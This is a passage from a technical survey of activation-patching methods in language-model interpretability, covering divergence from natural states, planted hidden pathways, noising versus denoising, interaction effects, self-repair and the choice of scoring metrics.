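Grant and colleagues call a divergence from the model's usual states harmless if it does not affect the computation the researcher wants to explain, and pernicious if it leads the model to rely on a mechanism it does not normally use.

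The clearest harmless case involves the null space of a weight matrix W, which contains every vector v for which Wv = 0. If an intervention adds such a vector to a state h, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the next layer receives exactly what it would have received anyway. Grant and colleagues extend this to any part of a network. A change is in the "behavioural null space" of that part if adding it to any of the relevant states leaves the output the same. Another harmless case arises when later layers read only the sign of a value. A swap might then combine a large positive value with other activations that never accompany it, but the output will be the same as with a small positive value.

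Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. A change that does not affect the final answer may still alter the intermediate layers, which would matter to a researcher studying them.

Grant and colleagues give an example of a pernicious swap between two natural inputs. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the model's decision depends on whether y is positive. On every natural input, h₁ and h₂ are equal and cancel each other, so only h₃ and h₄ affect the decision.

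| State | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Base, with h₂ from the source | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

After the swap, the decision is the same as for the source. The swap works only because it breaks the balance between h₁ and h₂; on natural inputs, h₂ makes no difference to the decision. From the swap alone, a researcher could reasonably conclude that the decision depends on information carried by h₂. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in real models, but the example shows that copying a natural value and obtaining the predicted answer are not enough to identify the mechanism.

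In the second example, an intervention activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on the relevant natural inputs. A small network assigns an input to class A if the outputs of three units add up to more than zero. Two natural states represent class A and two represent class B. To turn each B state into an A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes to it.

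| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both modified B states count as A, as intended. For the first, the decision comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural states. Grant and colleagues write that the intervention succeeds only by activating this pathway, but their numbers support this only for the first state. The second becomes an A through unit 1, which also responds to a natural A state.

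The paper points out that the effect disappears if one moves the modified state to the nearest point between the two natural A states. This test also has a weakness, because a mixture of natural states is not always a natural state. The nearest point is the exact average of the two A states, and the network computes a sum of zero for it, so the network would not classify it as A either.

The effects of hidden pathways can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extension of the same example, the first modified B state still leads to class A while a value from elsewhere in the network is below 0.75. Above 0.75, the network outputs a third class, which it would never do with natural states while that value was below 1. A researcher who tested the intervention only with the value below 0.75 would miss this change. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend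 repeating interventions in several contexts and reporting how far they depart from natural states.

### Keeping modified states close to natural ones

Their proposed remedy applies to methods such as DAS, in which training determines the directions to swap. Suppose an intervention should produce a state in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w. The researcher collects natural states with these values and averages them to obtain a target, h_CL, where CL stands for "counterfactual latent". Training then penalises the distance between the modified state ĥ and the target:

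L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term measures the squared distance between the two vectors, and the second lowers the penalty as their directions become more similar. The researcher adds this penalty, with an adjustable weight, to the usual objective of producing the predicted output.

Grant and colleagues tried this on an existing DAS experiment with a 7-billion-parameter language model. When the penalty had a small weight, the modified states moved closer to the natural ones, while interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. On an artificial task with ten classes, they trained with only the penalty, in a version limited to the directions that matter for the answer. The distance from the natural states along these directions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy remained above 99%.

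They also tested whether directions learned on some classes worked on others. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes tended to be lower when divergence during training was larger, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. This suggests that divergence does harm in practice, although all the runs used a single simple task.

The penalty reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and a state close to the average could still activate a hidden pathway. The penalty also requires the researcher to know which natural states have the right values. It can't be applied to an ordinary patch, which has no directions to train, so there it only gives a reason to choose prompts carefully. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell which divergences are harmful for a given claim.

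### A test with planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which successful interventions rely on a hidden pathway, so methods for detecting these interventions are hard to judge. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a September 2026 preprint, Liu and Chen solve this by adding hidden pathways to four existing models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Each planted unit computes

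a(x) = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The researchers set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any of their test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers do not change. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u can switch the unit on and alter the answer. The researchers can then remove the planted units and repeat the intervention. If the answer changes back, the original success came from the wrong mechanism.

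The experiments used two tasks. In one, the model chooses "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The experiments involved about 1.4 million interventions, including additional checks.

Liu and Chen compared several detectors. Some measure how far the modified state is from natural states at the same site. Another, by Grant and colleagues, isolates the unusual part of the modified state, adds it to other natural states, and checks whether the outputs change. Liu and Chen's own method reruns the intervention while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. A variant first moves the later activations towards combinations that occur in natural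 runs.

The table gives the range across the four models and two tasks, counting only interventions that produced the expected answer. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen success through the wrong mechanism scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Pathway uses silent neurons or drives neurons beyond their normal range | Every neuron stays within its normal range |
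|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Procedure of Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Holding later neurons within their range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving towards natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states was a poor guide to whether an intervention had succeeded through the right mechanism. On the pronoun task it was worse than chance for every model, because wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway allows a small change to alter the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. This is a problem for any remedy that only keeps interventions close to natural states.

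The high scores in the middle column call for some caution because Liu and Chen's detector looks for neurons outside their normal range, and these pathways were built to produce such neurons. The researchers therefore treat the results as a sanity check. The last column is a harder test because only the combination of neuron values is unusual. No detector worked reliably on it, and for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, none was clearly better than chance.

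The study also shows that optimisation can select the wrong mechanism. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the pronoun task in models with the more visible kinds of pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted units. On the verb task, the share ranged from 0.2% in one GPT-2 setting to 76% in one Qwen setting. When they penalised unusual activity in later layers during training, the share for GPT-2 on the pronoun task fell from nearly all successes to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Such dormant pathways are a particular concern when researchers swap only part of an activation.

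Planted pathways show what a detector can find but not how often similar pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen also applied their detector to unmodified models. These tests included IOI prompts for all but the smaller Pythia model. When they replaced the whole state at one position with a state from another prompt, none of the successful interventions appeared to depend on neurons outside their normal range. For the other standard interventions, the share was at most 0.8%. The main exception was a version of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B barred from using the most prominent directions. On the verb task, 49 of its 154 successes looked suspicious, all of them at the last token.

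This is reassuring for ordinary patching between natural prompts, but the check can miss wrong mechanisms. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved neurons outside their range, but at most 2.6% of the rest. It also examines only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention. The interventions all started from natural prompts, so the results do not apply to causal tracing.

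## The direction of the swap and effects that do not add up

Most of the experiments described so far copy clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. They can also do the reverse, called noising, and copy corrupted activations into a clean run. (Despite the name, noising does not require random noise. The corrupted activations usually come from a second prompt.)

With the landmark prompts, denoising means inserting an MLP output from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run and checking whether "Paris" becomes more likely. This tests whether the component is enough to restore the answer when the rest of the model is processing the wrong landmark. Noising means inserting the Colosseum output into the Eiffel Tower run and checking whether "Paris" becomes less likely, which shows whether the answer depends on the component when the rest of the model is processing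 the right landmark. A component can pass either test and fail the other.

Causal tracing uses denoising, as do Zhang and Nanda's comparisons. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising is now the default way to measure the importance of transformer components, so older and newer rankings often measure different things.

### AND and OR arrangements

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. Suppose each component has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In an AND arrangement, C is 1 only if A and B are both 1, while in an OR arrangement one of them is enough.

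| Arrangement | Restoring only A or only B in the corrupted run | Corrupting only A or only B in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C stays at 0 | C falls to 0 |
| C = A OR B | C rises to 1 | C stays at 1 |

Denoising misses A and B in the AND arrangement because patching one leaves the other corrupted. Noising misses them in the OR arrangement because patching one leaves the other clean. Both directions detect C in both arrangements.

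Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising reveals the head, the neuron and both embeddings, since the answer depends on all of them, but denoising reveals only the neuron. Restoring the head supplies "Nobel" but leaves the second word wrong. Restoring the neuron is enough because its saved value already reflects both correct words.

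The choice of prompts can change this result. If the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", restoring the head is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend small differences between prompts for exploratory work. The corrupted run is then missing less information, so denoising detects more components. Fewer components also have a corrupted value that could break the clean run, so noising detects fewer irrelevant ones.

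*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third arrangement, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately to a sum. Noising and denoising each find all the inputs of an ADDER gate, but only noising finds all the inputs of an AND gate, and only denoising finds all those of an OR gate. Since most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, they can miss parts of OR gates.

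The inputs a circuit should include depend on its purpose. A circuit meant to reproduce the behaviour on its own needs every input of each AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. A circuit whose removal is meant to destroy the behaviour needs every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate.

A researcher who tests single components in both directions can still miss some that matter. Suppose the output is 1 if A and B are both 1, or if D and E are both 1. Restoring any one of the four in the corrupted run has no effect, and neither does corrupting any one of them in the clean run. The researcher would have to swap them in pairs.

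### A network with two components

Real components usually make graded contributions, and the same problem then appears in the arithmetic. Take a network whose output is

y = 2a + ab

where a and b are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

| Run | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with a restored | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrupted, with b restored | 0 | 1 | 0 |
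| Clean, with a corrupted | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean, with b corrupted | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The total effect of changing the input is 3. Restoring a raises the output by 2 and restoring b does nothing, so the denoising effects add up to 2. Corrupting a lowers the output by 3 and corrupting b lowers it by 1, so the noising effects add up to 4.

The discrepancy comes from the term ab, which contributes 1 only when both components are clean. The effects measured by denoising leave out this contribution, while those measured by noising each include it in full. If the output were 2a + b, both directions would give 2 for a and 1 for b, and the effects would add up to the total.

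A researcher who only denoised would conclude that b is irrelevant. b has no effect when a is corrupted, but corrupting b in a normal run lowers the output by a third. Averaging the two directions gives 2.5 for a and 0.5 for b, which sum to 3. However, splitting the joint contribution equally is a convention, and averaging fails with three components. If the output is abc, each component has a denoising effect of 0 and a noising effect of 1, so the averages sum to 1.5, although the total effect is 1.

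### Two quantities called the indirect effect

The two definitions of the indirect effect also differ in direction. Meng and colleagues measure it by denoising, which gives 2 for component a and 0 for b. Definition 52 of *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, gives the noising effect if the input changes from corrupted to clean, which is 3 for a and 1 for b. However, its formula doesn't specify which input is clean. If the input changes from clean to corrupted instead, the formula gives −2 for a, the denoising effect with its sign reversed. Readers therefore need to know which input counts as the new one to interpret a reported value.

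The ambiguity predates language models. Pearl defined the natural indirect effect with the treatment held at its baseline, which corresponds to denoising if the corrupted prompt is the baseline. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, following earlier work by James Robins and Sander Greenland, calls this quantity the pure indirect effect. He uses "natural indirect effect" for the version with the treatment in place, which corresponds to noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues adopt his terms.

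Other recent papers keep the older usage. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) measures a "causal indirect effect" by denoising, using prompts that define a task through examples. A clean prompt pairs "Hot" with "Cold" and "Big" with "Small", then gives "Clean" for the model to complete the pair. The corrupted prompt replaces "Hot" and "Big" with "House" and "Eagle", so the examples no longer show that the task is to find opposites. A head's effect is how much the probability of the right answer rises when its activation in the corrupted run is replaced with its average activation from clean runs.

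### Interaction effects in transformers

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the difference between the two directions is a standard quantity in mediation analysis, the mediated interaction. For a component M, it is

INT = Y(clean) − Y(corrupted, M restored) − Y(clean, M corrupted) + Y(corrupted)

where Y is the output. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus INT. In the network above, INT for a is 3 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the contribution of ab. In the AND arrangement, INT is 1 for both A and B, and in the OR arrangement it is −1. A positive value therefore means that the component matters more when the rest of the model is clean, and a negative value means that it matters less.

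Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the denoising effect as the component's own contribution and INT as something noising adds. This depends on taking the corrupted prompt as the baseline. If the two prompts swapped roles, the noising effect would count as the component's own contribution, apart from its sign, so neither direction isolates a component better than the other.

Interactions are possible for every component of a transformer because the residual stream always carries other information around it. Later layers then process both together. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that, if the output varies smoothly,

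INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B is the same difference for everything that bypasses it. H̄ contains the average second derivatives of the output, which measure how strongly the effect of one change depends on the other. In the two-component network, both differences and the relevant second derivative are 1, so the interaction is again 1. INT is zero if either difference is zero or if the later layers add the two effects.

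The formula suggests interactions should be smaller when the prompts produce similar activations. To check this, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by their effects in each direction and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means complete agreement.

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, with one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
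| Indirect object identification (IOI), with the names exchanged | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names in place of the originals | 0.509 |

On the last two tasks, the rankings agreed even less in larger models. The correlation fell to 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI and to 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task. With such prompts, the direction of the swap largely determines which heads appear important.

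These results also raise doubts about some tests of circuit-finding methods. Nobody knows a trained model's true circuit for certain, so researchers often test these methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr builds from explicit instructions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these transformers and found practically no interaction in 99. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on these models and still fail on trained ones.

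### Heads that depend on the rest of the circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied IOI with 1,000 pairs of prompts. They made each corrupted prompt by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name was repeated. The clearest case is name mover head 9.9. Restoring it in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest denoising effect of any head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest noising effect. The interaction of −2.281 almost cancels the head's denoising effect. This resembles an OR arrangement, in which the rest of the model can produce nearly the same answer without the head.

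Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Nine of them (the duplicate token heads, plus previous token and induction heads, which help match a name with its earlier occurrence) had denoising effects close to zero, because information about a repetition is of little use in a run that still contains three different names. The full circuit has 26 heads. All nine ranked in the top 26 by noising effect, but only one did by denoising effect.

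The result depends on the corrupted prompts. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues exchanged the two names instead, the interactions nearly disappeared, and none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 under noising any longer. Head 5.5, one of the four, had ranked second with the unrelated names. Choosing similar prompts brings the two directions into agreement but can also hide heads that contribute almost entirely through interactions.

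Corrupting several heads at once adds further interactions between them. Corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. A single score can't describe the 118 heads outside the circuit, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact. They help when it is intact, so corrupting them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, so corrupting them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

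Interactions between pairs of heads can help show how a circuit is connected. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine detection heads. In every pair, corrupting either head reduced the other's effect, as expected if the detection heads supply the signal about the repeated name that the S-inhibition heads pass on.

They recommend studying interactions instead of trying to eliminate them. This is practical for selected groups of heads, but searching every group is impossible because GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far too many larger groups to test. The IOI results are also easier to interpret than most because earlier work had already sorted the heads by function.

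### Windows of layers

Researchers sometimes restore several adjacent layers together, as Meng and colleagues did for MLP outputs in their causal traces. If the layers acted independently, the joint effect would equal the sum of their separate effects.

Zhang and Nanda compared the two in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject in factual prompts. They used Gaussian noise for the corruption and probability as the score, as in the original traces. The peak in the middle layers was higher when they restored the whole window at once than when they added up the single-layer effects:

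| Layers restored together | Peak relative to the sum of single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.59 times |

Restoring one layer at a time produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. Across other combinations of corruption, score and window size, the peak from restoring layers together was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. As Zhang and Nanda write, larger windows make the localisation look more pronounced, but the excess over the sum is largest for windows of five layers and does not grow steadily with window size.

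The two-component network behaves the same way. Restoring a and b together raises the output by 3, which is 1.5 times the sum of their separate denoising effects. Components in an OR arrangement would have a joint effect smaller than the sum.

Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations. When a researcher restores only one layer, the later MLPs still process a partly corrupted residual stream and may add more corrupted information. Restoring the whole window prevents this for the MLPs inside it. Alternatively, the layers may jointly perform a computation that none of them can do alone, such as greatly increasing the logit of the right answer.

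If the layers work together, the tall peak reflects something about how the model recalls facts, but if the window mainly blocks corrupted information, the peak partly reflects how much of the damage the researcher has repaired. The ratios cannot distinguish between these explanations. Zhang and Nanda advise researchers to patch single layers first, to use windows only when the single-layer effects are small, and to attribute the result to the window as a whole.

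### Self-repair

Noising can also underestimate a component's importance because later parts of the model compensate for the change. Wang and colleagues saw this with the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family.

One study measured each layer's importance for recalling facts in two ways. The first was the layer's direct effect, meaning how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The second was the drop in that logit when the layer's output was replaced with its value from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing the output can also disrupt later layers that use it. The two measures were only weakly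 correlated in all but the late layers.

In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer than before. The contributions of most other attention layers hardly changed. Some late MLPs, which had been lowering the logit of the preferred answer, now lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout does not explain how it learned to compensate.

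Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurements to single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token after replacing the head's output, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers the logit by only 0.2. The new output adds roughly nothing, so ΔDE is about −0.5, and the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

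Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in the later layers of these models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the compensation was larger than the original contribution, so the model did better without the head. An average can therefore hide large errors in the score for a single prompt.

Some of the compensation does not come from any other head or MLP. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the final state of the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the length of that vector. Removing a head's output often shortens the vector, and dividing by a smaller factor makes the remaining contributions larger. If S′ is the factor after the intervention and no other component responds, then

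Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

In an invented example, the original logit is 10, ΔDE is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scaling repairs more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for about 30% of self-repair. They also trace part of the rest to small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head and do so less once it is removed.

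Self-repair can hide a component just as an OR arrangement does, so researchers can sometimes find the backups by removing the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests this on the eight documented backup heads in GPT-2 small. When the researchers scored each head by removing it alone, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, little better than chance. When they removed the three name movers first and scored heads by how much their importance grew, it did so 94% of the time. The method requires knowing which components to remove first.

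However, not all the heads in this group behave like backups in every experiment. In the study by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, three of the four that most resemble name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were corrupted. When the name movers were corrupted, the noising effect of another head, 10.2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switched from harming the task to helping it.

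*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) also disputes the word "repair", arguing that the apparent compensation reflects opposition already present in the undamaged model. On this view, some components push against an answer in proportion to how strongly others support it. When a researcher removes some of the support, these components push less, so the answer loses less than expected. The late MLPs in the Chinchilla model and the negative name movers in GPT-2 small fit this description. Corrupting one of the negative name movers, head 10.7, normally raised the logit difference by 1.25, but by only 0.62 once Vaidvanathan and colleagues had corrupted S-inhibition head 8.6.

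*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the compensation in GPT-2 XL into three parts: weaker suppression by heads that lower the logits of tokens they attend to, changes in the final scaling, and the net change in the contributions of all other components. When ten heads were removed, the third part supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of compensation. Because this part is a net change, it could come from backups that support the answer more, counterweights that oppose it less, or both. The paper also finds compensation after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits but leaves every head active, so self-repair can occur without the complete removal of a component.

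## How the effect of a swap is scored

A patched run produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers must reduce these to a single number to compare sites. Zhang and Nanda define three scores for this. In the formulas, r is the answer to the clean prompt, such as "Paris", and r′ is the answer to the corrupted prompt, such as "Rome".

- **Probability:** P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)
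- **Normalised logit difference:** (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted), where LD = logit(r) − logit(r′)
- **KL divergence:** D(P_clean ‖ P_corrupted) − D(P_clean ‖ P_patched)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when tokens that are likely under P have very little probability under Q. The third score therefore measures how much closer the swap brings the model's whole output distribution to that of the clean run.

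Suppose the logit difference is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The normalised score is

(1 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 5/10 = 0.5

so the swap has closed half the gap. A site with no effect scores 0 and a full recovery scores 1. A harmful component scores below 0.

The same run looks different on the other two scores. The answer r is e^LD times as likely as r′, so if the model gives practically all its probability to these two answers, the logit difference determines both probabilities. The table adds two more invented patches and divides each score by its value for a full recovery, so that 1 means full recovery in every column.

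| Logit difference in the patched run | Probability of r | Score by logit difference | Score by probability | Score by KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

The probability of the right answer hardly changes while that answer is far behind, rises steeply around a tie, and flattens out once the answer is well ahead. KL divergence falls most during the first part of the recovery, because it is largest when the model gives almost no probability to the most likely answer in the clean run.

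Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts, is coarser than any of these measures. If the algorithm predicts r, the first patch counts as a failure and the other two count equally as successes.

### A general form for all four scores

Geiger and colleagues treat all four scores as versions of one quantity, which they call an approximate transformation. An exact abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree after every matching intervention. The approximate version measures how well they agree:

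S_i∼P [ Sim( τ(Solve(L_i)), Solve(H_ω(i)) ) ]

As before, L_i is the network under intervention i, H_ω(i) is the algorithm under the matching intervention, and τ translates between them. The researcher chooses a measure Sim that compares the two states, a distribution P over interventions, and a statistic S, such as the average, that summarises the comparisons.

One example compares a model that adds two whole numbers with a simpler one that only adds multiples of ten. For 17 + 25, the full model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, while the simpler model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The two differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, so the average error is 4.5. Using the maximum instead of the average would give an error of 10.

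For the four scores, the distribution covers the swaps that the researcher performs, and the statistic is usually the average. What differs is the comparison, and therefore how much the algorithm has to specify:

| Score | What Sim measures | What the algorithm must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 1 if the answers agree, 0 otherwise | One answer |
| Probability | The network's probability for the answer | One answer |
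| Logit difference | The answer's lead over a chosen rival | An answer and a rival |
| KL divergence | Distance from a target distribution | A probability for every token |

The patching effect is then the change in this quantity caused by the swap. For all but the first score, τ also has to preserve the network's logits or probabilities, not just its top answer. The general form makes the scores comparable but doesn't determine which one to use.

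### How the score changes the map

Zhang and Nanda tested whether the choice matters for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They restored MLP outputs at every token position, five layers at a time, and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
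| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With token replacement, scoring by probability makes the last subject token look more than four times as important as the middle ones. Scoring by logit difference makes it look only slightly more important, and with noise instead of replacement, less important. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues scored their traces by probability, which may partly explain why the last subject token stands out in their maps.

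The shape of the probability curve could explain part of the contrast. In the invented example, the second patch raises the logit difference 2.5 times as much as the first, but raises the probability seven times as much. When the correct answer's logit is far below the other answer's in the corrupted run, sites with strong effects stand out more in probability than in logit difference.

### Harmful heads and the detection threshold

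Scoring by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, replacing the second mention of the subject leaves the right name with an average probability of 0.03. Probabilities can't be negative, so restoring a harmful head can lower that average by at most 0.03.

The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015. To pass Zhang and Nanda's threshold of two standard deviations, a harmful head had to score below 0.003 − 0.030 = −0.027. Negative name mover 11.10 scored −0.022 and was not detected, although it had removed most of the available probability. The other negative name mover, 10.7, passed the threshold, so it must have pushed the probability almost to zero. With noise, the corrupted probability was 0.13, so the probability could fall further, and both heads were detectable.

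They confirmed this with a stronger corruption that replaces all three mentions of names with unrelated names, which lowered the correct name's probability to 0.0005. Scoring by probability then missed both negative name movers, while scoring by logit difference still revealed them.

The threshold depends on the spread of effects across heads, so one very strong head makes the others harder to detect. Among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a single head with an effect of 0.18 would produce a standard deviation of about 0.015 even if all the others had no effect. The threshold also does not account for how much a head's average effect would vary across samples of prompts, so a head that falls below it may still have a small but reliable effect.

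On other tasks, Zhang and Nanda detected the fewest heads by probability when they corrupted the prompt by replacement. In the greater-than task, they detected five heads by logit difference. They detected three of these by probability and four by KL divergence, along with head 10.7, which KL divergence marked as harmful. In the Python task, they detected seven heads by logit difference, three by KL divergence and two by probability.

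### Dividing by a small probability

Some researchers report relative changes in probability. For arithmetic, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan used the score

½ [ (P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r)) / P_corrupted(r) + (P_corrupted(r′) − P_patched(r′)) / P_patched(r′) ]

When Zhang and Nanda applied this score to GPT-J with replaced numbers, they found an extremely sharp peak in the MLP layers, as in the original study. They attributed it to the first denominator, because the model gives the original answer almost no probability after replacement, and dividing by that probability greatly magnifies the differences between layers. Noise leaves the original answer with more probability, so the effect was much smaller.

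For a single prompt, the first denominator is the same at every layer, so dividing by it stretches the plot without changing its shape. It distorts an average over prompts more seriously. Suppose a patch raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 on one prompt and from 0.0001 to 0.0101 on another. The relative changes are 1 and 100, and their average is 50.5. Nearly all of that average comes from the second prompt, where the patch added only a tenth as much probability.

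### Logit difference and its limits

Zhang and Nanda prefer logit difference for two reasons. It can detect harmful components even when the right answer starts with almost no probability, and subtracting one answer's logit from the other's cancels the contribution of components that affect both equally. Their example is an attention head that raises the logits of all names, which helps GPT-2 produce a name but doesn't help it choose between "Mary" and "John". Scoring "Mary" alone would include that head's contribution.

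The logit difference requires a wrong answer to compare with the correct one. Adding noise to a prompt doesn't determine which wrong answer to use, so Zhang and Nanda used the answer to the matching replacement prompt. The choice can change the result, since a component that helps distinguish Paris from Rome may not help distinguish Paris from Lyon.

Logit difference also ignores every other token. If a swap lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by five each, the score doesn't change, even if the model would now continue with "the". A rise in the score may come entirely from a drop in the wrong answer's logit.

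Tasks with several right answers require further decisions, such as how to combine the answers' logits. For the greater-than task, Zhang and Nanda add up the logits of all correct years and subtract the sum for all years that are too low. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it changes this score whenever the two groups contain different numbers of years. Averaging the logits within each group would avoid the problem.

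KL divergence is preferable when no single wrong answer is the obvious one to compare with the right answer, or when the aim is to find everything that restores the clean output, including the components that make the model predict a name at all. Zhang and Nanda consider it reasonable for finding circuits. However, it penalizes any departure from the clean distribution, even when a patch makes the model more confident in the right answer than it was in the clean run. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names in the IOI prompt, KL divergence also missed both negative name movers, which logit difference detected. When only one of the two scores reveals a component, the changes in individual logits will usually show why.

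### Estimating the effect from a gradient

Whichever score they choose, researchers need a separate run for every site. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Let M be the score, a the activation in the run to be patched, and δ the difference between the replacement value and a. The exact effect of the swap and its estimate are

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Δ̂ = ∇_a M · δ

The gradient ∇_a M gives the slope of the score with respect to each number in the activation. The estimate assumes that this slope stays the same from the old value to the new one. One backward pass, the calculation used in training to find gradients, gives the slopes for every site in the model. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, so the 500-prompt sweep of GPT-2 small would take 1,500 passes instead of 72,000 patched runs.

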